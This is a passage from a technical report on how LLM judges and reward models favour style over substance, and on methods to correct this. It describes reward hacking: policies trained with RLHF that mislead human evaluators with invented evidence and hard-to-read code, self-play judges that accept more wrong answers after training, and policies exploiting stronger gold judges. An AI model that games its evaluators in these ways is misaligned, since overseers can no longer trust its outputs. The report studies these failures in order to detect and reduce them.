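| Average | 0.566 | 0.501 | 0.504 | 0.759 | 0.554 | 0.899 |

Without the helper, the judges preferred the better substance only about half the time on average. The helper raised this rate a great deal but hardly changed the average sensitivity to style. The average SBI fell only because the two smaller judges became less sensitive to style, while the two larger ones became more sensitive. A simpler remedy, prompting the judges to consider style before scoring, left SBI slightly worse at 0.581 and raised SRR only to 0.551.

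The remaining sensitivity to style matters when a laboratory uses a judge to pick which ideas to pursue. Restyling the ideas changed 4.6% of the membership of the top five and 15.9% of the top thirty.

### Splitting a training gain into style and substance

The same kind of rewriting could show how much of a trained model's higher score comes from style. The numbers that follow are an illustration, not a published result. Take answers from a model before and after preference training, rewrite each old answer in the new model's style and each new answer in the old model's style, and have the judge score all four versions. Suppose the average scores are:

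| | Old style | New style |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old substance | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| New substance | 5.3 | 6.6 |

Training raised the score from 5.0 to 6.6, a gain of 1.6. It divides into three parts:

- substance: 5.3 − 5.0 = 0.3
- style: 6.2 − 5.0 = 1.2
- interaction: 6.6 − 5.3 − 6.2 + 5.0 = 0.1

The interaction is the extra value that the new style has when the substance is also new. The two-part split earlier in this report changes substance first, so it includes the interaction in the style effect, for a total of 1.3. Changing style first would include it in the substance effect, for a total of 0.4. Style accounts for 81% of the gain if substance changes first and 75% if style changes first, so the order matters little here.

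The parts are also less certain than the total. If scores have a standard deviation of one point and there are 400 prompts, each average has a standard error of 0.05. The interaction combines four averages. If they were independent, its standard error would be 0.1, as large as the interaction itself. But the four versions answer the same prompts, which usually makes the comparison more precise.

The closest published measurement is in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026). They trained small Qwen and Llama policies against small reward models and scored the results with a "gold" reward, the average of two larger reward models. Depending on the pairing, 41% to 66% of the gain in the training score did not appear in the gold score. In one run, this share rose from 7% after 50 steps to 39% after 600, which fits the earlier argument that a model tends to learn quality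 first when it can already find good answers.

Wang and colleagues then removed one behaviour at a time with fixed rules and scored the answers again. Formatting accounted for 35% of the unsupported gain when a Qwen policy trained on a Qwen reward model, but at most 4% under the Llama reward model. All eight rules together accounted for 6% to 30% of the gain. Growth in length was associated with another 14% to 30%, but this estimate is correlational and overlaps with formatting.

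At least half remained, and some of that was not style. Policies trained on the Qwen reward model invented details about nonexistent books, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of tests. The study also doesn't test every combination of old and new substance with old and new style, and its gold reward is itself a judge that may be biased toward certain styles.

### What would spoil the split

In the two-by-two table, the old answers in the old style and the new answers in the new style are originals, and the other two entries are rewrites. Suppose the rewriter also polishes the text, which adds 0.4 to the score of each rewrite. The rewrites' scores then rise from 5.3 and 6.2 to 5.7 and 6.6. The apparent gain from substance more than doubles to 0.7, while style becomes 1.6 and interaction becomes −0.7. RATE's remedy can be applied here too, by rewriting the originals into the other style and back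 so that all four versions have been through the rewriter.

Using a rewriter from a different company than the judge's would not remove the judge's preference for model-written text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five language models chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same item. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges did so 36% of the time. The models' extra preference for their own text averaged only 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), far smaller than their shared preference for model-written text. These were older models, and some later studies did find self-preference.

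Rewrites that alter the content are a more serious problem, because no arrangement of the comparisons fully corrects for them. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three language models 86 student essays on self-driving cars, together with an expert's comments. Even when asked only to correct the grammar, the models changed the meaning. One student had written that the country was perhaps not ready for such cars. Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed this to a claim that the country was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages".

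The models may have made some of these changes in response to the expert's comments, and the study's main measure, the distance between numerical representations of the texts, depends on wording as well as meaning. But students who revised their own essays after the same comments changed them much less and in more varied directions, while the models' edits all moved the essays in the same direction.

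That common direction would distort the split. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) gives an idea of how strong it can be. The study had a model rewrite advice in a different register while keeping the verdict, stance and depth. Only 36.5% of the 15,705 rewrites kept the adviser's original persona. Advice from "Stoic" and "Doomer" personas often became "Healer" advice, and the median length rose from 51 words to 116. If a rewriter pulls all answers towards the same content, the old and new substance become more alike and the measured gain in substance shrinks. Rewriting twice could shrink it further.

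The risk that a rewrite changes the substance probably grows with the size of the change in style. In the human check of SciStyleBench, 97.5% of paraphrases kept the scientific substance, compared with 87.5% of the variants that combined grand vision, novelty and practical promise. In a split where substance contributes only 0.3 points, errors in one of every eight rewrites could matter.

Rewrites that don't rely on a language model avoid some of this. A program can delete markup without changing the words, but it can't make a paragraph sound less confident. Professional translation is another option, and it doesn't depend on a model to preserve the meaning. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used 14,042 multiple-choice questions professionally translated into 14 languages. Seven judges chose between a right and a wrong answer, one in English and one in another language,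 and the researchers swapped which one was in English. When the question was in English, most judges were more accurate if the right answer was also in English, so they were favouring English for its own sake. Familiarity, measured by perplexity, explained only part of this preference. Language is an unusual kind of style, but the design varies correctness and presentation separately, much as the two-by-two table does.

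Discarding bad rewrites helps, but it can introduce a bias. *DynaCF* (2026) measures how much a reward model's preference shifts, and whether it flips, when the preferred answer is rewritten without its formatting, tone or verbosity. If an answer has no valid rewrite, the method records its sensitivity to style as zero. Answers whose style is hardest to separate from their content are therefore counted as if style had no effect on the model's preference.

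## Checking the judge against answers it cannot see

Rewriting an answer can show how much its style adds to the score, but the score for the substance still comes from the judge. To measure quality independently, researchers have mostly used questions with known answers and programs with automatic tests. The strictest design is a hidden answer check, a test of correctness that researchers keep from the judge and don't use to train the policy.

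### Benchmarks with known answers

*Style Outweighs Substance* (ICLR 2025) began by comparing four leaderboards' results for eight leading models. HELM and LiveBench, which use questions with known answers, correlated at 0.94. Arena, which uses people's preferences, and Arena-Hard, which uses a language model's, correlated at 0.81. Correlations with the two known-answer leaderboards were lower, at 0.65 and 0.68 for Arena and 0.40 and 0.51 for Arena-Hard.

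These figures don't support the paper's claim that judges' preferences do not correlate with concrete measures of alignment. The correlations are weak but not zero, and with only eight models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.40 runs from about −0.4 to 0.9.

For a larger test, the researchers built SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing benchmarks into a set of about 152,000 questions with known answers. It scores models separately on world knowledge (including mathematics, coding and reasoning), instruction following and safety. The researchers took three versions of Llama 3 8B, each trained on a different collection of written examples, and trained them further with DPO on the UltraFeedback preferences. The table shows the scores before and after DPO. The last column is the win rate on Arena-Hard, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

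| Written examples | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tülu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

Preference training raised the judge's score in every case, while world knowledge fell by one to two points. The changes in instruction following are smaller than the margins of error of about 3.5 points on each score. The Magpie model's safety score, however, improved by five points. The UltraChat row is less reliable than the others because the paper elsewhere gives different figures for the same model, with an Arena-Hard score of 4.36 before DPO and a safety score of 46.8 afterwards.

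DPO does not seem to cause the pattern. The researchers tried four other preference-training methods on the UltraChat model, and each at least doubled its Arena-Hard score. Changes in world knowledge ranged from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 0.4.

The measured abilities improved mainly in the earlier stage, supervised fine-tuning. Among the published datasets the researchers compared, models trained on larger ones scored higher for knowledge, instruction following and safety, but not on Arena-Hard. The datasets also differ in quality and subject, so size may not be the cause. The researchers argue that varied prompts matter more than specialised ones, but their evidence is mixed. Training on Numina-CoT, a specialised dataset of 860,000 examples, led to a mathematics score of 13.0, compared with 10.7 for Bagel, a general dataset of four million.

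To see what the judge was rewarding, the researchers had it rate answers on five criteria as well as overall. Averaged over four judge models, the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. These correlations don't prove that style determined the overall scores, because a judge that favors an answer for other reasons may also give it a high style score.

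They also altered the answers of their highest-scoring model and measured how much its Arena-Hard score fell. Changing one important fact in each answer reduced the score by 13%, compressing the answers as far as possible reduced it by 63%, and making the tone sarcastic reduced it by 96%. GPT-4o-mini, the judge in this test, was clearly more sensitive to tone than to factual accuracy. But the percentages also depend on how drastic each change was, and the instructions for the sarcastic version specified an obnoxious and irritating tone.

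SOS-Bench and Arena-Hard also use different questions. A model that gets better at drafting letters would deserve a higher score on Arena-Hard even if it did no better on a science test. Showing that a judge is wrong about particular answers requires checking those answers.

### Human approval and a disputed experiment

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), checked human judges against answers the judges could not see. For question answering, they used QuALITY, which has questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The policy, a version of Llama 2 7B, had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. For programming, they used APPS, a set of problems with about 34 tests each, and counted a program as correct only if it passed every test.

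The researchers trained the policies with PPO. For question answering, they used one reward model trained to imitate people's ratings of similar arguments and another trained on Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

Thirty-five freelancers then judged the answers, with the passage in front of them and three minutes for each question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. None of the judges knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more money for correct verdicts. RLHF barely improved accuracy, but the judges approved of the answers more often after it. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong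 both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Gain in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions, ratings of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. They don't seem to have become careless, since the ones who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

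The trained model's wrong arguments contradicted themselves less and contained more convincing invented evidence. Its programs became harder to read, so the students had to rely on their own tests. One of these programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's attempt. Hard-to-read code is partly a matter of style, unlike the invented evidence.

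In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original code cut the passages to 482 tokens before giving them to the policy. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The code also gave the reward model the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the passage. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with this code, the policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

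A policy that lacks the text containing the answer can learn only to make its answers sound correct, and the reward model can't distinguish these from answers that are correct.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, and had the policy reason before choosing an answer. With the reward model based on general preferences, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas with the original code it had fallen as the reward rose. When they removed the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall. They attribute the original problem entirely to the missing text, but this last run suggests that the choice of model or prompt also mattered.

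The original researchers replied that the missing text was deliberate, because people with little time can't check a long article either. They also said that popular training software often truncates text, and that they had never rewarded the model for deceiving anyone or prompted it to. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper mentions neither restriction. They add that judges in the earlier work the paper drew on had other help, such as a tool for verifying quotations.

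In their critique, Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study's human evaluations or test its reward model based on ratings of arguments. They also found that the code had cut off about 35% of the programming problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but they did not retrain the programming policy.

The evaluators did have the passages, so the study still shows that people can approve more wrong answers after the policy is trained. But the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so we can learn little from the effect sizes about training in which both models have the text they need.

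### Self-play with a hidden answer check

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), the judge had all the information it needed. Zhou tested self-play, in which a single model writes answers, judges them and trains on its own verdicts. In each of two rounds, Qwen3 4B wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, and DPO then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected.

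The judge saw the question, the final answer and the working, but no answer key. A program compared the final answers with the key, and neither the judge nor the policy received the result. To keep accuracy low, Zhou also made the policy answer without its usual reasoning.

On 1,319 new mathematics problems, the model, acting as its own judge, accepted 71.6% of its answers before training and 93.8% afterwards, averaged over three runs. Its accuracy did not improve, going from 20.9% to 20.2%.

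The pass rate combines the judge's treatment of right and wrong answers. Let a be the policy's accuracy, TPR (the true-positive rate) the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and FPR (the false-positive rate) the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

pass rate = a·TPR + (1 − a)·FPR.

Before training, TPR was 0.964 and FPR was 0.651, so the pass rate was 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716. After training, in the run for which Zhou gives both rates, TPR was 0.965 and FPR was 0.906. The judge accepted right answers as often as before, so the higher pass rate came almost entirely from wrong answers.

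Subtracting a from both sides gives the gap between the judge's verdict and the truth:

gap = (1 − a)·FPR − a·(1 − TPR).

FPR can't exceed 1, and the last term can only reduce the gap, so

gap ≤ 1 − a.

At any given moment, this bound holds by arithmetic, because a judge can't accept more than 100% of answers. Zhou calls it falsifiable, but it is a prediction only if a is the accuracy before training, which assumes that training won't make the policy less accurate. The experiments also show how close training comes to the limit.

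| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3 4B, no reasoning | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3 8B, no reasoning | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3 4B, with reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3 4B, TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

The gap can be small even when the judge is unreliable. When the policy was allowed to reason, the judge still accepted 54% of its wrong answers, but the policy gave few wrong answers. The same judge could do much more harm on harder problems, where the policy is often wrong. A developer who tests a judge only on easy questions could miss this risk.

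Zhou ran two controls to help identify the cause. The policy and the judge began as the same model, so training might have made the judge more lenient instead of changing the answers. Zhou therefore had the original, untrained judge score the new answers. Its acceptance rate for wrong answers also rose, from 65% to 89% on a subset of 128 problems. In another run, Zhou kept the training method but rewarded answers that matched the answer key. The gap then changed by less than one percentage point, and accuracy rose by three points.

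### Convincing errors without extra style

The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than those it had accepted before, and they were cleanly structured, with mistakes in the arithmetic. Wrong solutions had come to look more like right ones, so the judge was responding mainly to plausibility, which is part of an answer's substance under the earlier definition of style. Deleting markup would not expose such errors. A regression that corrects for a preference for long answers could even raise the score, because these answers were short.

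This is good evidence that length and formatting do not explain the result, although Zhou does not report whether the answers also sounded more confident. The pattern may depend on the policy. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B, the pass rate rose in three of five runs, and the answers in those three runs became longer. The share of answers that hit the length limit rose from 14% to between 40% and 44%. Accuracy did not change, so the judge was still accepting more wrong answers, but length may have contributed to the higher pass rate.

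The same problem can arise without any training. Zhou had Qwen3 1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and then pick the one it judged best. As the number of candidates rose from one to 16, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true one grew from 0.20 to 0.59. The share of chosen programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

### Why the judge should answer first

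Telling the judge to check the work more carefully made little difference. When Zhou instructed it to solve each problem itself before scoring and to reject the answer if it was uncertain, it still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing, and to accept the policy's answer only if the two matched. False acceptances fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout.

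A judge that reaches its own answer independently will accept a wrong one only if it makes the same mistake. It can't do that more often than it makes mistakes of any kind, so

FPR ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy.

Qwen3 4B solved about 93% of these problems when it could reason, so an independent judge should have accepted at most 7% of the wrong answers. The judge that was only told to solve the problem accepted ten times as many, so the answer it was shown must have influenced its verdict. Once the judge had to commit to a number, its verdict depended on whether that number matched the one in the answer, and a persuasive explanation no longer helped.

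Hiding the policy's answer from the judge altogether worked just as well. On the full test set, the judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones. When Zhou used these verdicts as the training reward, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers. The better judge prevented false progress, but the policy's accuracy stayed about the same.

The conditions favoured this method because the judge could reason and the policy could not, which made the judge much better at the task. In the Gemma experiment, the judge that solved problems itself could write up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge could write only 256. Some of its advantage may have come from the extra computation. The figures of 71.9% and 1.2% are each based on fewer than 100 wrong answers.

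Having the judge write its own answer first can widen the gap if the judge can't solve the task. On the coding problems with 16 candidates, it reduced the gap for Qwen3 8B from 0.38 to 0.23 but increased it for Qwen3 1.7B from 0.59 to 0.64, because most of the smaller model's own solutions were wrong. The method also needs a final answer that a program or a judge can match, so it doesn't suit tasks like writing short stories, where two good responses on the same theme may not share a sentence.

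### A judge can agree with the gold judge and still fail in training

For open-ended tasks such as writing stories, developers often test a judge by measuring its agreement with a better judge on a fixed set of answers. Liu and colleagues, whose experiments with reasoning judges came up earlier, found that this test can be misleading. They compared their small judges with the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, on 738 answers, then trained policies on each small judge's scores. On their agreement scale, 100 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

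| Judge used for training | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's score for the policies |
|---|---:|---|
| Qwen3 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | fell after an initial rise |
| The same, with marking criteria from the gold judge | 89.7 | also showed reward hacking |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 85.9 | rose to a high level |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.3 | rose to a high level |
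| Qwen3 4B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 85.1 | stayed low or fell |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 86.0 | stayed low or fell |

The 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but it led to much worse results in training. A likely reason is that the 738 answers resembled the ones the judges had learned from. A policy in training keeps producing new kinds of answers, including ones that an ordinary model would almost never write, and we can't infer how a judge will treat them from its agreement on familiar answers.

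Larger differences in agreement may still be informative. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two models that checked answers to medical and science questions against lists of criteria. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a reference panel 76% to 82% of the time, and gpt-oss-120b agreed 92% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, the scores it gave rose sharply, but the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. With gpt-oss-120b, the model's scores stayed close to the panel's, but the panel still rejected 15% to 28% of what the model newly credited during training. The researchers caution that the panel is a better reference than either model but can still be wrong.

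The same caution applies to the apparent successes in the table above, including the Llama policy with the formula mentioned earlier. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 of its outputs and found the formula throughout. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to guard against it, but the gold judge still gave these outputs high scores.

The policy scored 89.6% on Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, just above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%), which are far larger models that do attempt the task. The formula worked less well on the benchmark's hard prompts, where the policy scored 39.1%. But another policy, trained on a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, even with corrections for style.

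Not every policy found such a strategy. Those that began from Qwen models did worse on Arena-Hard, and Liu and colleagues suspect the starting model made the difference. These judges date from 2025, and newer ones may resist this strategy. But the result shows that an 8-billion-parameter model can find a weakness in much stronger judges by training with only a small one.

### When a second judge adds little

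Suppose two judges each accept 10% of wrong answers. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of wrong answers will get past both. If they make the same mistakes, 10% will, and the second judge adds nothing. Training makes this worse, because the policy learns to produce the kinds of answers both judges wrongly accept.

Zhou measured this overlap by giving the self-play model's wrong answers to judges not used in its training. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that each judge accepted before and after training in one of the three runs.

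| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3 4B, the judge used in training | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

All the other judges accepted more wrong answers after training, although the policy was not trained on their scores. If the three judges on the panel had made independent mistakes, all three would have accepted 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918, or about 47%, of the wrong answers. In fact, all three accepted 55.2%. Llama alone accepted 56.8%, so the other two judges caught almost none of the errors that Llama missed.

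Zhou explains this with a simple model. Let s be how plausible a wrong answer looks, and let q_i(s) be the chance that judge i accepts it. If every judge is more likely to accept a more plausible answer, then

E[q_1(s)·q_2(s)·q_3(s)] ≥ E[q_1(s)]·E[q_2(s)]·E[q_3(s)].

The left side is the panel's false acceptance rate, and the right side is the rate independent judges would have. When an answer is so plausible that every judge would almost certainly accept it, requiring a majority or unanimous vote doesn't help.

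Using the panel for training didn't solve the problem either. When the policy was rewarded only if all three judges accepted its answer, accuracy did not change, but the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73% on the smaller test set. The share accepted by Qwen3 14B, which wasn't on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

Shared weaknesses may also explain the odd pattern in Liu and colleagues' results. The judges that led to high gold scores had learned to reason by imitating the gold judge, and they may have learned its weaknesses along with its standards. If so, a policy that learned to exploit one of these judges could also exploit the gold judge. The judges that had not imitated its reasoning had other weaknesses, which the gold judge could detect. GPT-4.1, the judge for Arena-Hard, comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b, so the two may have similar weaknesses.

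A better check would be one that a persuasive answer can't influence, such as an answer key or hidden tests. Stories and advice have neither, so someone has to read them. Reading was enough to expose the formula in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The invented statistics in Wen and colleagues' experiment would be harder to catch, because a reader would need the original passage and much more than three minutes.

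## Taking style out of the reward, and what the attempts show

A developer who suspects that a model's gain is mostly style can remove the style from the reward and see how much of the gain remains. In an early example, a reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained on WebGPT matched people's choices 61.5% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 52.6% when the training data no longer favoured longer answers, according to Lamparth and colleagues, who reviewed 30 attempts to correct such biases. Guessing would give 50%, so the reward model lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

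As with the regressions on votes, a correction for length can remove substance too, and it can miss other kinds of style.

### Changing the preference data

Deleting the formatted examples is the simplest correction, but it doesn't work well. After Zhang and colleagues did this, their reward model still slightly favoured bold text, and the policy trained on it still used more bold text and lists. Deletion removes the evidence that judges like a feature without adding any evidence that they are indifferent to it.

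In *RRM* (short for "robust reward model"), Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) added examples instead. They point out that if 80% of the winning answers in a dataset are longer, a reward model can be right 80% of the time by counting words. Both answers in an ordinary pair respond to the prompt, so the model can do this without using the prompt.

Their method groups each prompt with two others chosen at random. Each of the three has a chosen and a rejected answer, which makes six answers and 15 possible pairs for the first prompt. One is the original pair. The other 14 get their labels from two rules:

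- If only one of the answers was written for this prompt, it wins (eight pairs).
- If neither was, they tie (six pairs).

Suppose 60% of chosen answers and 40% of rejected ones contain a list. In the original pairs, a list helps to predict the winner. In the eight pairs under the first rule, the winners are the prompt's own chosen and rejected answers in equal numbers, and the losers are an equal mix of chosen and rejected answers from other prompts. Half of each group therefore contains a list, so a list no longer helps to predict the winner.

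Liu and colleagues argue that training on these pairs removes any causal link between preference and features that don't depend on the prompt. That claim seems too strong. A reward model could satisfy both rules by checking whether an answer is on topic, and still use lists to decide between two on-topic answers. The original pairs, which remain in the data, would encourage this.

The measured results are still good. The accuracy of a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B rose from 80.6% to 84.2% on RewardBench. When the researchers used the reward models to choose pairs for DPO, the policy trained with the new one had a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 52.5%, compared with 33.5% for the policy trained with the ordinary one. Lamparth and colleagues add that the new policy's answers were shorter. However, the new reward model's score on RewardBench's reasoning questions fell from 94.6 to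 90.6. The added pairs also trained the reward model to judge whether an answer addresses the prompt, so we can't credit the whole improvement to removing style.

Bharadwaj and colleagues targeted particular features, such as jargon. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, leaving the chosen answer and the verdict unchanged. They then fine-tuned reward models on these altered pairs together with ordinary examples from Arena.

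The average gap between how often the reward models and people chose the version with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Disagreement with people's majority verdicts fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.8 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. Disagreement on length fell by only 3.4 points, a small change given how inconsistent the human verdicts on length were.

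For lists, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for sycophancy from 40.6% to 44.4%. This is probably because the answer with the feature loses in every added pair, which trains the reward model to penalize the feature, when the aim was to match people's preference for it. That suits jargon, which people disliked. But people chose the structured version almost as often as the reward models had, so there was little to correct. The researchers didn't train a policy on the corrected reward models.

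### Separating length inside the reward model

ODIN, a method from 2024, gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length. Their sum has to predict the preferences:

r = r_Q + r_L.

In outline, the training loss is

Bradley–Terry loss on r + λ · (|ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length)),

where ρ is a correlation and λ sets the weight of the second part. The loss is small when the length output follows length closely and the quality output doesn't. Developers then discard the length output and train the policy on r_Q alone.

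According to Lamparth and colleagues, ODIN reduced the quality output's correlation with length to nearly zero, and the resulting policies scored higher than ordinary ones at the same length. Two other groups had less success. One found that the ODIN policy won 28% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 31%, although its answers were shorter (206 tokens against 261). The other measured a length-controlled win rate of 12.2% for ODIN and 19.0% for the ordinary policy. ODIN's score was below the 17.0% the model had scored before any preference training, so that attempt may have gone wrong.

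ODIN measures length bias with a correlation, which assumes that each extra word adds about the same amount to the score. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, dropped this assumption. They first train an ordinary reward model. A small second network, f, then sees only the length of each answer and learns to predict the reward by maximising |ρ(r, f(length))|. Finally, the reward model trains on

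Bradley–Terry loss + |ρ(r, f(length))|,

so it has to predict people's preferences while making its score unpredictable from length. The two networks take turns, switching every eight steps.

The fitted curve rose almost linearly for short answers, then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly for very long ones. A fixed penalty per word would therefore penalize long answers too much.

In Lamparth and colleagues' test data, the chosen answer was the longer one in 58% of pairs. After the correction, the reward model's accuracy fell on those pairs and rose on the others, and overall accuracy changed by less than a point. They report that length-controlled win rates rose and answers became shorter in all seven settings they tried. This is some of the better evidence that a reward model can lose much of its length bias and still train a good policy, although the results lack error margins.

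### Penalising length during training

A developer can also leave the reward alone and charge the policy for each token. In DPO, there is no separate reward to subtract from, so length-regularised DPO builds the charge into the loss. The objective becomes

maximise E[r − α·length] − β·KL.

Rearranging its solution, as for ordinary DPO, gives the loss

−log σ(β·(ℓ_c − ℓ_r) + α·(length_c − length_r)),

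where c and r stand for the chosen and rejected answers, ℓ is the logarithm of an answer's current probability divided by its probability at the start of training, and σ is the Bradley–Terry curve. The last term lets length explain part of each verdict. Suppose α is 0.01 and the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer. At the start of training both values of ℓ are zero, so the loss already treats the verdict as 73% likely. The pair then changes the policy about half as much as it would in ordinary DPO. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the pair changes the policy about one and a half times as much.

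The method shortens answers, but the evidence on quality is weaker. In one set of runs on summarising online posts, with β at 0.05, Lamparth and colleagues report that two penalties lowered the win rate from about 56% to about 45%. GPT-4 was the judge, and nobody measured its length bias in that test, so part of the drop may come from a preference for longer summaries. The penalty also left much of the policy's length bias in place. When the researchers measured it on the policy's own answers, length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in the policy's implied reward in 11 of 12 settings.

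Lamparth and colleagues tested a plain penalty themselves. They trained Llama 3.2 3B by GRPO on the score of a Skywork reward model minus λ points for every 100 tokens, with four runs at each value of λ:

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
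| Accuracy on MMLU | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The penalty shortened the answers, but the model got many more trivia questions wrong and sounded slightly more confident. The runs without a penalty show no such change, so the penalty caused it. Lamparth and colleagues use the term bias substitution for cases where one feature is no longer rewarded and training exploits another that the reward model also scores highly. Hedges add words, and reward models tend to score them lower, so the penalty and the reward model both push the policy to drop them.

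That account explains only part of the result. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 percentage points, of which 15 came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues didn't check directly whether the reward for confidence was responsible. Training without a penalty had also added only 12 tokens to the average answer, so there was little extra length to remove. The larger penalty made the answers much shorter than they were originally.

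They also derive a simple case that shows when such a penalty will do harm. Suppose the reward is the sum of length, confidence and true quality, and that these are normally distributed across the starting model's answers. Removing length from the reward changes the ideal policy's averages by

change in quality = −cov(length, quality) / β

change in confidence = −cov(length, confidence) / β,

where cov is the covariance across the starting model's answers. If its longer answers tend to be better, the correction lowers quality. If its longer answers hedge more, the correction makes the policy sound more confident. The same reward model and the same correction can therefore help one policy and harm another, and no test of the reward model on a fixed set of answers would tell a developer which to expect.

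### Projecting out a direction

Fein and colleagues corrected reward models without retraining them. After a reward model has read an answer, it holds a long list of numbers, h, from which its last layer calculates the score. The researchers looked for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to length. They ran the model on verbose and concise correct solutions to the same mathematics problems, averaged h over each group, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length one. The result is a direction p. To remove it, they replace h with

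h′ = h − α(p · h)p,

where p · h measures how far h points along p, and α is normally 1. For example, if p is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (5, 0), then p · h is 3 and h′ is (3.2, −2.4), which has no component left along p. To remove several biases, they subtract one such term for each direction, after making the directions perpendicular to each other.

This table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above a wrong one, before and after the projection:

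| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Verbose, before | Verbose, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |

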